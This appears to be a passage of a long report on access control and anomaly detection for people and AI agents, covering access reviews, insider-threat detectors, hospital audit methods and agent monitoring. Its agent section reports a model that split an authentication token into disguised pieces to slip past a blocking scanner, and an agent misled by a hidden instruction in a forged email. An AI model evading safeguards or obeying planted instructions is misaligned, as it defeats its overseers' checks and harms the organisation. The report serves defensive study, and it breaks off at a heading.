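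Scope includes purpose, which software can't check by comparing sets of actions. Patil's example, "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations", could describe community support or a sale of data to insurers. The system therefore uses a language model to judge whether a subtask contradicts the original goal. The standard model detected 1.7% of malicious subtasks, and a version trained on 190 government examples detected 88.3%. In Patil's test with carefully reworded attacks, the purpose check caught only 3 of 23.

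Even for actions, the comparison requires agreement on which scopes contain which others. *Overlaying Governance* notes that this ordering differs from field to field. Someone must define whether "edit budget reports" falls within "edit finance documents" before software can compare the two.

Zhou and Zhang describe two further ways in which authority can grow even though every link appears to narrow it. One is by delegating the same quantity limit more than once. For example, an agent that may buy one item can authorize two purchasing agents to buy one each. Neither has more authority than its parent, but together they can buy two items. To prevent this, the system must keep a shared count and let an agent reserve the item before buying it. In the invoice example, a payment limit would likewise need a shared total and reservations.

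The other problem is that the system can issue a credential that permits more than the user did. Suppose a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the system turns this into a credential that permits sending mail. The mail service would check the credential correctly and still let the agent write to Bob. A narrowing check that compared only credentials would find nothing wrong with the chain, because the first credential already lacked the user's restriction.

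### Periodic access reviews

Many organisations rely on access reviews, also called access certifications, to find excessive grants. Managers or system owners go through lists of permissions and decide which to keep. Managers can usually judge what an employee's job requires, but system owners are more likely to know what each permission allows. Regulations on financial reporting and health data, among others, require such reviews. The reviews are usually due once a year, but *Rethinking User Access Certifications* (Schira, 2018) suggests matching their frequency to the risk, for example by reviewing high-risk transactions quarterly and read-only access annually.

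Reviewers probably revoke far too few permissions. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, asked ten specialists what share of permissions in medium and large organisations is excessive, and the answers averaged 22.8%. They also cite a real case from *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021), in which reviewers revoked only 1.2% of permissions. If the specialists' estimate held for that organisation, and every revocation was correct, the review removed about one excessive permission in nineteen. But the estimate is a judgement about organisations in general, and this one may have had a smaller share of excessive permissions than most.

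Reviewers' incentives favour approval, because a colleague who wrongly loses a permission can't work and complains at once. Wrongly keeping a permission has no visible effect, and the reviewer shares the blame with everyone who approved it in earlier years.

Baumer and colleagues also ran an experiment without these pressures. They gave 102 participants, mostly students of business informatics and IT security, a description of a fictional marketing department and asked them to review 160 permissions, half of them excessive. The average review took 22 minutes, or about eight seconds per decision. The published averages imply that participants revoked about 61 of the 80 excessive permissions and 9 of the 80 legitimate ones. People can evidently do this task fairly well when the answers are in a short document and half the permissions are excessive, but reviewers at work rarely have either advantage.

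It is harder to find out how often people approve without reading, because a careless approval looks the same as a careful one in the record. In the experiment, one participant accepted everything and another rejected everything. Across all participants, time spent did not correlate significantly with quality, but the six who finished in six minutes or less made the permissions worse on average. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to keeping needed permissions and excluding unneeded ones, averaged 77.1%, compared with 87.2% for the permissions before anyone reviewed them.

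Forcing reviewers to slow down may not make them think more carefully. One specialist told Baumer and colleagues that when the specialist's organisation required a written note for each permission, one reviewer filled every box with question marks. In the experiment, participants who saw "reject" already selected revoked 77 permissions on average, compared with 68 for those who saw no preselection, but their decisions were no better.

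An organisation can look for careless reviewing in the share of permissions its reviewers remove, but Schira observes that a very low share may mean either excellent controls or tired reviewers. It helps to compare this figure with the share of users who lose permissions. If many users each lose one permission, the organisation is probably granting that permission too freely. If a few users lose nearly everything, it may be failing to close the accounts of people who leave. The organisation could test reviewers more directly by planting some obviously excessive permissions and seeing whether reviewers remove them.

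### What revocation must reach

Once a reviewer decides to revoke a permission, someone has to remove every route to it. Okta's *Security access reviews*, a guide to its identity software, lists the user's access to the resource, specific permissions within it, and the groups that confer access. An employee who loses a direct permission but stays in a group with the same permission still has it. A reviewer may also have to decide which of two conflicting permissions a person keeps. The US Department of Justice's *Making Access Decisions* gives the example of someone who can both approve vendors and pay them, under a policy that no one may do both.

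For a delegation chain, revocation must also reach the delegates further down. Patil's service marks the offending grant and all its descendants as revoked, but how soon this takes effect depends on how often the agents check. High-risk tools check with the service before every call, so revocation takes effect immediately. For medium-risk tools, an agent checks at regular intervals and may continue until the next check. The service reviews low-risk actions only after they happen.

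By then, some effects cannot be undone. Zhou and Zhang explain that revoking access to a data source prevents future reads but does not erase copies the agent has already made. It also does not cancel a request another service has accepted. If the lookup agent loses its permission at noon, the false bank details remain in the database, and the payment agent will still use them that afternoon.

An agent's memory can also preserve a withdrawn permission. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents whose memory contained policies and approvals that were no longer valid. On the two memory systems with this weakness, the agents acted on revoked material in 583 of 720 runs (81%). In other scenarios, where the agents' instructions included a rule against the unsafe action, they did so in 116 of 900 runs (12.9%). The scenarios differed in other ways, so the rule may not account for the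 whole difference. Filtering what the agents could retrieve from memory reduced the figure to zero in every scenario. A company that revokes an agent's approval should therefore clear it from the agent's memory as well as from the permission system.

### Calendar or trigger

Scheduled reviews can leave a bad grant in place for months. If permissions become unnecessary at random times, an annual review reaches them after six months on average, and a quarterly review after about six weeks. More frequent reviews shorten the wait but give reviewers more work, and Baumer and colleagues found that longer reviews were associated with greater frustration.

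Schira recommends starting a review whenever a person's role or permissions change, and using scheduled reviews only for permissions that haven't come up this way. This spreads out the work, and reviewers see a few permissions at a time while the reason for the change is fresh. In the invoice example, the company would have examined the lookup agent's edit permission on the day it was granted. Schira doesn't measure whether this approach catches more suspicious grants.

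An alert can also start a review. If the widening-use detector flags the 9:14 edit, a reviewer could suspend the lookup agent's permission while someone phones the supplier. While a review is open, Okta's software lets reviewers restore access they revoked earlier in it. A mistaken suspension then causes an hour or two of delay, which should make reviewers less reluctant to revoke access.

But event-triggered reviews miss projects that fade out without anyone closing them. Their permissions last until the next scheduled review because no role changes and no alert is sent. An expiry date on each grant would end many of these leftover permissions without a reviewer. Expiry dates are close to essential for agents, whose grants may last only minutes and would never appear in an annual review.

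Both kinds of review are also limited to a single organisation. Reid and colleagues point out that when agents from several organisations work together, no single one can control the whole system. If an outside firm ran the lookup agent, the company could end its own grant to that firm but might never learn which other agents the firm had given access to the supplier records.

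## How is unusual behaviour by people detected, and how well does it work?

The widening-use detector compares what a delegate does under a grant with what the delegate did at first. Security teams have applied the same idea to people for decades. In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), Dorothy Denning described a program that keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour. It compares each new entry in the audit log with the user's profile, reports entries that depart from it, and updates the profile when necessary. The model works on any type of computer and does not depend on how an intruder gets in.

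A company that uses this model can detect a kind of fraud it hasn't seen before, as long as it has enough records of ordinary behaviour to recognise a departure. But most changes in behaviour are innocent. Updating the profile also helps a patient thief, who can copy slightly more files each week until copying hundreds looks normal.

Products for user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) still follow this outline, but they have many methods for deciding what counts as a departure. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) built versions of most of these methods and ran them on the same logs. The logs came from a simulated company of 200 people that produced about 415,000 events a day and was modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. The test covered 26 types of attack, including an employee using emergency access when there is no emergency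 and an approval arriving seconds after the request.

### The main methods

The simplest method flags anything a person has never done before. For example, it would flag an accounts clerk who normally opens supplier records but opens the payroll table for the first time. The program stores pairs, such as (clerk, payroll table), and checks whether each event adds a new one. Canale's version checks for a person's first use of a device, application or dataset, among other things. The method raises false alarms because honest people often do new things when they join projects, replace laptops or cover for colleagues.

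A second method looks for volumes far from a person's mean. If the clerk's daily count has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, then a day with 90 records has a z-score of

(90 − 40) / 10 = 5,

which means that it lies five standard deviations above the mean. The mean has to be for the right time. In Canale's simulation, nightly backups moved about 30 times as much data as daytime traffic. A baseline that ignored the hour raised false alarms during the backups and missed 12 of 14 suspicious spikes in copying between sites, because the backups made large volumes look ordinary. Baselines for each hour missed 7.

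The signs that reveal misuse may depend on how long it lasts. In *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data*, Beadles and Cain (2026) trained a model to assess separately whether activity occurred and how much there was. It detected short attacks mainly because activity appeared where there was usually none. In longer attacks, the amount of activity also helped, until random noise made the amounts unreliable. Beadles and Cain chose how much weight to give each assessment using the same data on which they tested the model, so it could be less accurate on new data.

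Comparison with peers can clear a person whose activity looks alarming against their own history. At the end of the financial year, the clerk might open 200 records in a day, but if the other clerks open about 180, there is little to investigate. Peer comparison can also expose someone who has misused access from the start, and so shows no change from their own baseline. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (Kausar, Muallem and colleagues, 2026) includes a score for how far each person's day departs from those of others in the same role. The comparison doesn't help when peers share the bad habit, like the nurses who routinely override access rules.

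An isolation forest flags cases that are easy to separate from the rest. Suppose a program counts the records each clerk opens and the data they move in each working hour. It picks one of these two measures at random, splits the hours at a random value, and repeats this within each part until every hour is alone. If most hours involve between 0 and 15 records, separating one of them from its neighbours takes many cuts. An hour with 300 records is usually alone after one or two, because almost any cut between 15 and 300 separates it from the rest. The program builds many of these sets of random cuts, called trees, and flags the hours that need the fewest cuts on average.

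This method still needs a threshold. Canale's version flags an hour if it scores above 99.5% of the hours in the training data, so about one ordinary hour in 200 will be flagged. A company where 1,000 people work eight hours a day would get about 40 false alarms daily, even if nobody's work changed.

Sequence models use the order of events. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, found that short runs of the requests a program makes to the operating system distinguish normal from abnormal behaviour in several common Unix programs. The same approach can be applied to a person's actions. If the clerk always opens an invoice, reads the supplier's record and then pays, a sequence model would flag an edit to the record before payment, even though the clerk has permission for all of these actions. Canale's model flags an event if it isn't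 among the ten most likely to follow the previous two. It ignores time, so it treats two events the same way whether they are a second or a week apart.

Finally, a program can draw a graph of who uses what. Each line records actual use, unlike the lines in the previous section's graph, which showed grants. The clerk and several colleagues connect to the supplier database, while only the personnel department connects to payroll. A new line from the clerk to payroll is stranger than a new line to an invoice archive that the other clerks use, even though both are first-time events. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) describes a hospital system from 2014 that worked like a shop's product recommendations. It used the habits of similar employees to predict which patients' records an employee would open, and flagged accesses that did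 not fit.

More elaborate graph methods are not always better. Canale trained a neural network to identify unlikely new lines in the graph, but it was worse at ranking attacks than a simple count of each person's or resource's connections.

### Combining weak signals

Suppose that within an hour the clerk signs in from a new laptop, opens payroll for the first time and downloads more than usual. Each of these probably happens to someone in the company every day, but the combination is rarer. Canale combines such signals with a rule known as noisy-OR. Each person starts with a risk *r* of 0, and every signal has a weight *w* between 0 and 1. When a signal arrives, the program updates the risk:

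*r* becomes 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*).

With weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the risk grows as follows:

| Signal | Weight | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| New laptop | 0.4 | 1 − 1 × 0.6 | 0.40 |
| First use of payroll | 0.5 | 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Large download | 0.3 | 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.79 |

The program raises an alert when the risk reaches 0.7 and there are either at least two different signals or one with a weight of at least 0.5. The clerk would therefore trigger an alert by opening payroll, and the download would raise the risk to 0.79.

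The rule comes from probability. If each weight were the chance that a signal indicates misuse, and the signals were independent, multiplying the (1 − *w*) terms would give the chance that all of them were innocent. But signals are rarely independent. For example, someone with a new laptop may also be starting a new job with new duties. Canale found that the final scores are useful for ranking alerts but poor estimates of probability, so a risk of 0.79 does not mean a 79% chance of misuse.

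Risk also fades, halving every six hours. If the clerk's three signals came six hours apart, the risk would be 0.40, then 0.60, then 0.51, and no alert would follow. This keeps small oddities from slowly adding up to an alert about an honest person, but it can also help a thief avoid detection by spreading the work over several days. When Canale lengthened the half-life from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day.

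Common signals get less weight. If a rule fires 100 times a day in a company where misuse is rare, nearly all of those signals must come from honest work. Canale's stronger version of this discount is

*w* = *s* / (1 + *f*/10),

where *s* is the signal's original score and *f* is the number of times a day its rule fires. A signal with a score of 0.8 keeps a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.07 if it fires 100 times. Compared with a milder, logarithmic discount, this cut false alarms from 290 to 30 a day in the simulation, while the share of attacks found stayed at 62%.

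The discount can also hide misuse that resembles common activity. When Canale simulated a company that installed 300 harmless new programs a day, this method found 5% of attacks that used new malicious software, down from 70%.

Combining signals works only if the program can link the ones that belong together. A stolen account might leave one faint trace on a laptop, another in a sign-in log and a third on a server. Canale's graph version passes 40% of a signal's weight to directly connected people, devices and services, but not through anything with more than 150 connections, because a widely used service would otherwise spread suspicion to everyone. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, these links raised the share of attacks found from 62% to 81% for attacks that crossed several types of system. They made little difference for attacks confined to one type (63% and 66%). When Canale removed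 the inventory that records who owns each device, false alarms rose by 64%, because the program then treated a person and their laptop as two separate suspects.

### Recall within an alert budget

A detector with high recall is still useless if it raises too many false alarms. In Canale's simulation, a set of fixed patterns for known bad behaviour found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day, more than any team could investigate. An alert budget is the number of false alarms a day that reviewers can handle, and recall within the budget is the share of misuse found before false alarms exceed it. Canale calculates this by sorting the alerts from highest score to lowest and working down the list until false alarms exceed ten a day.

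Measured this way, the fixed patterns found no attacks, and even with a budget of 100 they found only 1%. The sequence model found 81% of the attacks by people, more than any other method, but it raised about 14,000 false alarms a day overall and found only 4% of all attacks within budget. Noisy-OR with the stronger discount found 49%. The best method added exceptions for rules that often fired on harmless behaviour, then combined the remaining signals through the graph. It found 71%, compared with 52% for the rules and their exceptions alone.

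These figures are somewhat generous because the calculation uses the correct answers to set the threshold, which a real team must choose in advance. When Canale set thresholds on three simulated periods and tested them on seven others, the best methods found about as many attacks as before, but exceeded ten false alarms a day in two to four of the seven. With ten times as many people and events, one of the combined methods found 32% of attacks within the budget, down from 62%.

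The exceptions also depended on knowing what attacks to expect. Canale wrote 16 of the 26 types of attack before setting the rules and exceptions, and the other ten afterwards. With no limit on false alarms, the best method found 97% of the attacks of the earlier types and 30% of the later ones. A company needs the exceptions and combined signals to keep the number of alerts manageable, but a dishonest employee who tried a new type of attack would still have a good chance of going undetected.

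### Results on CERT and LANL

Canale also ran the methods on two datasets made by others. CERT r4.2, from a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, simulates the logons, web visits, emails, and use of files and removable devices of about 1,000 employees over 17 months. Seventy of the employees misuse their access. The last column of the table gives the corresponding result from Canale's own simulation.

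| Method | Insiders found | False alarms a day | Precision | Found within 10 a day | Found within 10 a day, own simulation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Individual baselines | 89% | 291 | 0.5% | 53% | 7% |
| Isolation forest | 17% | 23 | 0.7% | 13% | 3% |
| Sequence model | 100% | 12,399 | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |
| Graph fusion | 47% | 5.4 | 4.0% | 47% | 18% |
| Noisy-OR fusion | 46% | 1.5 | 11.6% | 46% | 10% |
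| Noisy-OR, stronger discount | 30% | 0.9 | 8.6% | 30% | 49% |

The individual baselines, which include first-time events and unusual volumes, found 62 of the 70 insiders, but only about one alert in 200 was correct. The two best fusion methods found only 33 and 32 insiders, but raised a tiny fraction of the false alarms. Canale concludes that fusion loses about half the recall but makes the workload much lighter.

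However, a team that can handle ten false alarms a day would have done slightly better with the baselines alone. By checking only the baselines' highest-scoring alerts, it would have found 37 insiders instead of 33, though a difference that small could be chance. Fusion is better for a team with less time because it produces far fewer than ten false alarms a day.

The ranking of the methods changed between the two simulations, which is more worrying. The stronger discount was by far the best of these six in Canale's own simulation but fell to fourth on CERT. A company therefore can't pick a method from a published ranking without testing it on its own logs.

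Detection was much harder in the real logs. The LANL dataset contains 1.05 billion sign-in events from 58 days at Los Alamos National Laboratory, during which a red team (a group that imitates attackers) used the network. Setting aside a week of data for training left 169 red-team cases to find. Individual baselines found 37% of them but raised 32,000 false alarms a day. None of the methods in the table found any cases within a budget of 10, or even 100.

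Only one alert succeeded within budget, and it came when Canale added signals from the graph neural network to the fusion. That alert concerned a red-team account and covered 19 of the 169 cases, while the method raised 7.5 false alarms a day.

The main difficulty was that the red team's sign-ins looked like millions of legitimate ones in which someone used a machine for the first time. Fusion reduced the weight of this very common signal to almost nothing, and it had no other signal to combine it with, because the dataset contained only sign-ins and no records of who owned which machine. The result is therefore a poor guide to what a company could achieve with several kinds of log. Still, nearly all the methods failed in the only test of them here that used real sign-ins from a large organisation.

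### How realistic the test data are

Researchers depend on simulated data because companies rarely share logs of employees' behaviour, and the few known cases of misuse are especially sensitive. Kausar and colleagues, for example, developed their detector in one simulation and used CERT r4.2, a simulated dataset made by others, as an "external generalization benchmark". Success on CERT shows only that a detector works in a second simulation. Beadles and Cain note that CERT's makers cautioned that such data can be used to test whether a detector finds well-defined anomalies, but not how well it would work in a real organisation.

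In one study, security specialists found CERT's logs unrealistic. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chimera*, asked five specialists to rate the realism of 100 log entries from each dataset they compared, on a scale from 1 to 5. CERT averaged 1.78. TWOS, which records real students in a five-day security competition, averaged 4.25, and ChimeraLog, the team's own dataset, in which language models play the employees, averaged 4.20.

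The specialists mainly complained that much of CERT's text is meaningless. Yu and colleagues found that CERT's daily pattern of activity looks normal, while the students in TWOS were active around the clock. The low score therefore matters most for detectors that analyse the text of emails, and less for those that count logons and files. The specialists also rated version 6.2, whereas Canale used r4.2.

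Yu and colleagues also tested whether detectors trained on one dataset work on another. Four detectors trained and tested on CERT had F1 scores from 0.91 to 0.96. F1 is a single figure that balances precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Three of the four CERT-trained detectors flagged everything when they were tested on ChimeraLog. Their recall and false-positive rate were both 100%, and their F1 was 0.46. It was that high only because 30% of the test cases were misuse, far more than in any normal company. The fourth detector did no better. Most of the detectors trained on ChimeraLog also got worse when they were tested on CERT, so CERT's poor realism is not the only problem. Behaviour that is normal in one workplace can be abnormal in another, so a detector has to be trained on data from the workplace where it will be used.

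### Equal scores and unequal workloads

F1 can also hide how many innocent people a detector flags before its final verdict. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) tested ten language models as analysts of 51 days of simulated company records. Each model first chose which employees to examine more closely, then gave a verdict on each of them. The main scores covered two guilty employees, one disgruntled and one malicious.

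DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both had an F1 of 0.80 for their final verdicts. Each correctly accused the two guilty employees and wrongly accused one innocent employee, for a precision of two thirds and a recall of 100%. But in a period before any misuse began, DeepSeek flagged 1 of 48 innocent employees (2.1%), while Llama flagged 39 (81.3%). Llama matched DeepSeek's final accuracy only because it went on to examine almost everyone. In a real company, this would mean going through the messages and activity of dozens of people who had given no cause for suspicion.

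With only two guilty employees, F1 is also a very coarse measure. One more false accusation lowers a score of 0.80 to 0.67, and one fewer raises it to 1.00. The models differed on only one person, a colleague of the malicious employee whose credential had been stolen. The malicious employee phoned him, and 17 minutes later someone signed in to his account from an unknown device. All ten models linked the call to the sign-in, but eight still labelled the colleague a suspect. The other two inferred that someone else was using his account, since his ordinary sessions had continued that day on his usual devices.

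When someone uses a stolen credential or a lent password, the log records the owner's name, so an alert that correctly identifies an abnormal session can lead an investigator to the wrong person.

Flynt also included a careless employee whose only mistake was putting a password or similar secret in the description of a code change. A rule that requires two suspicious signals would never flag that mistake, however serious it was. Flynt therefore added a separate scan for single events that are dangerous on their own, much as Canale lets one heavily weighted signal raise an alert.

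### The reason for a flag

A reviewer who receives an alert needs to know what caused it. Simple methods make this easy because the program can report, for example, that a clerk opened 90 records instead of the usual 40. Detectors built from neural networks give a score without a reason, so researchers try to extract a reason from the network's internal activity.

*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) tested such explanations on CERT. The detector was trained on data from employees with no recorded misuse. It reads a description of an employee's day and predicts each piece of the text from what came before. The worse its predictions, the higher the day's anomaly score.

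Part of that score reflected who the employee was. The text contains a profile of the employee, including department and personality, as well as the day's actions. When Angdembay scored only the actions, the detector got better at telling an insider's days of misuse from the same person's ordinary days. The chance that a day of misuse scored higher than an ordinary one rose from 68% to 85%. The usual way of testing detectors gives little weight to this comparison, because 99.5% of the pairs of days it uses belong to different people. The profile still affected the better score, since attaching someone else's profile to the same actions made them look more unusual.

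To explain the flags, Angdembay looked for features (patterns of activity inside the network) that were more active on insiders' days of misuse than among a comparison group of other employees. Changing the comparison group, or giving each person equal weight, replaced many of these features with others. The five original features were active on only 14 of 73 days of misuse that had not been used to choose them, and those 14 days came from two people. This part of the analysis was exploratory and involved only five insiders, but it shows how an explanation of "insider behaviour" can instead describe the habits of one or two people.

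Angdembay then removed a set of five features from the network to see whether the detector relied on them. Its predictions got worse on days of misuse, but by at least as much on ordinary days. The detector was using the features to predict behaviour in general, so they could not explain why it had flagged a particular day.

The measured effect of removing features depends on the comparison used. Angdembay compared each removal with the most similar change that left the features in place, but "most similar" can be defined in several ways. In 33 of 34 runs, shifting the definition by at most 18% of the distance between two standard ones was enough in theory to erase the result. In practice, a shift of that size removed at least 58% of the measured effect or reversed it.

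The reason given for an alert also depends on the comparison group in much simpler detectors. It may be the 200 records opened in a day if the clerk is compared with their own past, or the new laptop if they are compared with other clerks at the end of the year. Both reasons can be true, but they suggest different questions to ask the clerk. Angdembay recommends that anyone who audits such explanations disclose the comparison group, and a reviewer also needs to know it.

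### Clearing an access with a work reason

The most direct way to judge an unusual action is to check whether the person had a reason for it. Companies often have this information in another system. For example, an engineer who signs in at 3 a.m. looks less suspicious if the schedule shows they were on call. When Canale removed the on-call schedule from the detection rules, false alarms rose from 67 to 76 a day.

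Hospitals have taken this idea furthest, because they have trouble restricting access in advance. Medical students and junior doctors may change departments every week, and wrongly refusing someone access can endanger a patient. Many hospitals therefore give staff access to far more records than they need, and look for misuse afterwards. Counting accesses doesn't help much, because someone curious about a neighbour opens only one record, far fewer than a busy nurse opens in the course of normal work.

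Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, instead search the hospital's database for a path that connects the patient to the employee. For a nurse, the path might be:

patient → appointment → doctor → doctor's work group → nurse

This gives a reason anyone can understand. The patient had an appointment with a doctor the nurse works with. An access either has such an explanation or doesn't, so there is no score to interpret. An appointment with someone unconnected to the nurse wouldn't count, because it explains why the patient was at the hospital but not why this nurse opened the record.

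Fabbri and LeFevre tested the method on a week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, in which about 12,000 employees made 4.5 million accesses to the records of 124,000 patients. Appointments, visits, documents and earlier accesses by the same person explained 90% of the accesses. Most of that 90% came from treating an earlier access as a reason for a later one, so someone who opened a neighbour's record out of curiosity would have an explanation for opening it again.

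First accesses are therefore the real test, and appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11% of those. The database usually named the doctor in charge but not the nurses working with them, so Fabbri and LeFevre inferred work groups from the log itself by linking employees who opened the same patients' records. A shared record counted for less if many other employees had also opened it. One resulting group clearly matched the cancer centre, and another matched psychiatric care, including the medical students working there that week. These groups explained accesses better than official departments did, since doctors and nurses who work together often belong to different departments. With the groups added, the method explained over 94% of all accesses on the last day of the log.

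The shortest paths explained 13% of first accesses, and 34% after the researchers added orders for laboratory tests, medication and X-rays. *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (Fabbri and Lefevre, 2013) later used patients' diagnoses as well. The system filters out explained accesses, so the hospital's compliance officer has fewer to review.

If 6% of a week's 4.5 million accesses had no explanation, the hospital would still have about 270,000 to examine. Gaps in the hospital's data would probably account for many of these, but no compliance office could read them all. The hospital would still need to rank the unexplained accesses, perhaps with the baselines described above.

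It is also hard to choose when to check an access. Healthcare IT News' *Cybersecurity 'context' matters when protecting patient data, expert says* quotes Fabbri, who also founded a company in this field, on a doctor who sees a patient but writes the note 24 hours later. A program that checks immediately would find no note to explain the access, but waiting a day would give a snooper more time.

It is also unclear how much real snooping the method would catch. Fabbri and LeFevre had no list of known misuse, so they created false accesses by pairing employees and patients at random. Few of these had an explanation, but in a hospital this size a random employee almost never has a connection to a random patient. Real snoopers may choose patients they do have a connection to. If a nurse opened the record of a colleague treated on the same ward, the database would contain a path linking them, and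 the method would treat the access as explained.

A missing explanation is therefore a reason to ask questions, and the hospital in the warning-email trial worded its messages accordingly, telling employees that they had opened a record "without a known work-related purpose". An explanation shows that the employee could have had a legitimate purpose, but not that the employee acted on it. The assistant who reads about a takeover while sorting the manager's mail has a good work reason for opening the message, but could still misuse the information.

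People can also fabricate reasons for unusual behaviour. In the invoice example, a program could clear the change of bank details if it found a letter from the supplier announcing a new account. A fraudster who knew this would forge the letter first, so the program should accept only evidence that neither the delegate nor an outsider can create alone.

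## What changes when the delegate is an AI agent?

Security teams can also run the methods built for employees on the logs of AI agents, but opinions differ on how well they work. One view is that an agent's normal behaviour is easier to establish than a person's because its job is narrow. The lookup agent in the invoice example reads bank details all day, while an employee might also cover for a colleague or look up a neighbour out of curiosity. The opposing view is that an agent's normal behaviour is harder to establish, because agents vary their steps, may exist for less than a minute, change with every update to the underlying model, and often share accounts with people or with each other.

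### Which agents have a stable baseline?

The best evidence for the first view comes from ordinary software. Canale's simulated company included services that call one another in regular patterns, and a check for first-time connections found every new link between them. Another baseline, which tracked data volume by account, database table and hour of the day, found 29 of 39 thefts that left traces in only one log and added no false alarms.

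An AI agent with one job, a few tools and its own identity resembles such a service, but its behaviour is harder to predict. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) points out that a conventional program's normal behaviour stays largely within what its code specifies, while a language model chooses from a wide range of possible actions, including rare and unsafe ones that are hard to anticipate. The lookup agent had permission to edit supplier records all along. For three months it only read them, which shows only that nothing had yet prompted it to edit one. A departure from a narrow agent's baseline is easy to spot, but a clean history is less reassuring than it would be for fixed software.

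General-purpose agents don't have a regular pattern of work. A coding agent might fix a bug on Monday and move a database on Tuesday, using different tools each day. With a strict baseline of normal behavior, nearly every new job sets off an alarm. A baseline loose enough to allow all of these jobs will also allow a good deal of misuse.

Even the length of a run can help predict failure in one job but not in another. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested agents that served simulated customers of an airline and a shop. In the airline tasks, a randomly chosen failed run was longer than a randomly chosen successful one about 74% of the time. In the shop tasks, the figure was only 46%, so a length limit learned from the airline tasks would not have helped detect failures there.

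The same experiments suggest that a baseline can become unreliable when a model changes. One detector compared the wording of each run with that of successful runs. When GPT-4o played the customer, the detector ranked a failed run above a successful one about 80% of the time. When an open model played the customer, this fell to 55%, barely better than chance, although the agent was the same. A company that replaces the agent's own model should expect at least as much trouble. A second detector, which measured the agent's internal activity instead of its words, was not affected, but companies that rent a model over the internet usually can't see that activity.

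*AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent's first baseline. It then suggests updating the baseline weekly for agents in active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. If a company changes an agent's model every month and restarts the baseline each time, it will lack a settled baseline for half the month or more. AWS also advises comparing anomalies with the dates of model and configuration changes. This helps because an update tends to change the behavior of every copy of an agent at once, while a stolen credential may affect only one.

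An agent that runs for 30 seconds can't supply two weeks of data for a baseline. In Pogorelec (2026), *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, the security chief of a software company cites such an agent as an example of one that is hard to audit. The security team may see network traffic from the machine and still not know which agent sent it. One remedy is to build the baseline for the agent's definition (its instructions, model and tools) and compare each copy with that baseline. A thousand short-lived copies of the lookup agent would provide a good baseline within a day. This remedy doesn't help when an agent writes new instructions for a helper that will do one job and then shut down.

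A company also has to notice that the agent exists. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) presents a program that scans Windows computers for agents that employees run without approval. Only about one in three scans detected an agent that worked intermittently, and none detected the agents that ran most briefly.

Shared accounts mix a person's behaviour with an agent's. Canale and Soulis argue that patterns of activity aren't enough to separate the two, because every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. In a small test on one computer, two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin as an agent. The researchers' own detector, which also checked which remote service the program was using, flagged none. An agent therefore needs its own identity before anyone can build a useful baseline for it.

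Agents are easier to baseline than people when they have one job, a fixed set of tools, their own account and a model that rarely changes. They are harder to baseline when they are general assistants or coding agents, when another agent creates them for a single task, or when they use a person's login.

### Comparing an agent with its task

For a general-purpose agent, whether an action fits the current task is a more useful test than whether the agent has done it before. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes Uber's monitoring system, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work. The agent reads the user's SSH keys, which allow sign-in to other computers, and then sends a web request. A coding agent might properly do both while setting up a server, but they are alarming here because summarising a ticket requires neither.

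This resembles the hospital's search for a work reason, but the evidence is better. A hospital has to infer from appointments and work groups why a nurse opened a record, whereas an agent usually has a written instruction that predates its actions.

Judging an action this way requires four kinds of evidence. The instruction shows what the user wanted, such as "look up this supplier's account number". The grant shows what the user was entitled to ask for. A clear instruction to edit the record doesn't authorise the edit if the user has no right to make it. The sequence of tool calls and their details shows what the agent did. The results of those calls show what the agent had read before it acted. If a hidden instruction in a forged email led the agent to edit the record, that instruction would appear in the results. Without the results, the edit would look like the agent's own mistake.

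Once an hour, Uber's software reads the files that coding tools store on each laptop and collects the instruction, the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and the configuration of its tools. Li and colleagues considered a gateway between agents and their tools but concluded that it would miss much of this context. Mishra and Sharad's gateway records the grant, which Uber's software does not, but ignores the prompts. A company that wants all four kinds of evidence would have to combine the two and store a lot of private material. Uber removes passwords and similar secrets where it can, keeps the records for 13 months, and lets only security staff read them.

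The evidence has to cover the whole run, because an agent can do something unacceptable through steps that are each acceptable on their own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an authentication token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program was running, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. OpenAI responded with a monitor that checks the entire run and can pause it until the user has reviewed it.

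Comparing an agent's actions with its assigned task cannot catch misuse that begins with the instruction. If a dishonest employee tells the lookup agent to enter a friend's account number and the agent obeys, its actions will match the task perfectly. The company would have to find the fraud in the employee's behaviour or have someone else confirm the account. The comparison also helps little when the instruction is vague, such as "sort out this supplier's invoices".

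### Matching a run to its task: Trajectory Guard

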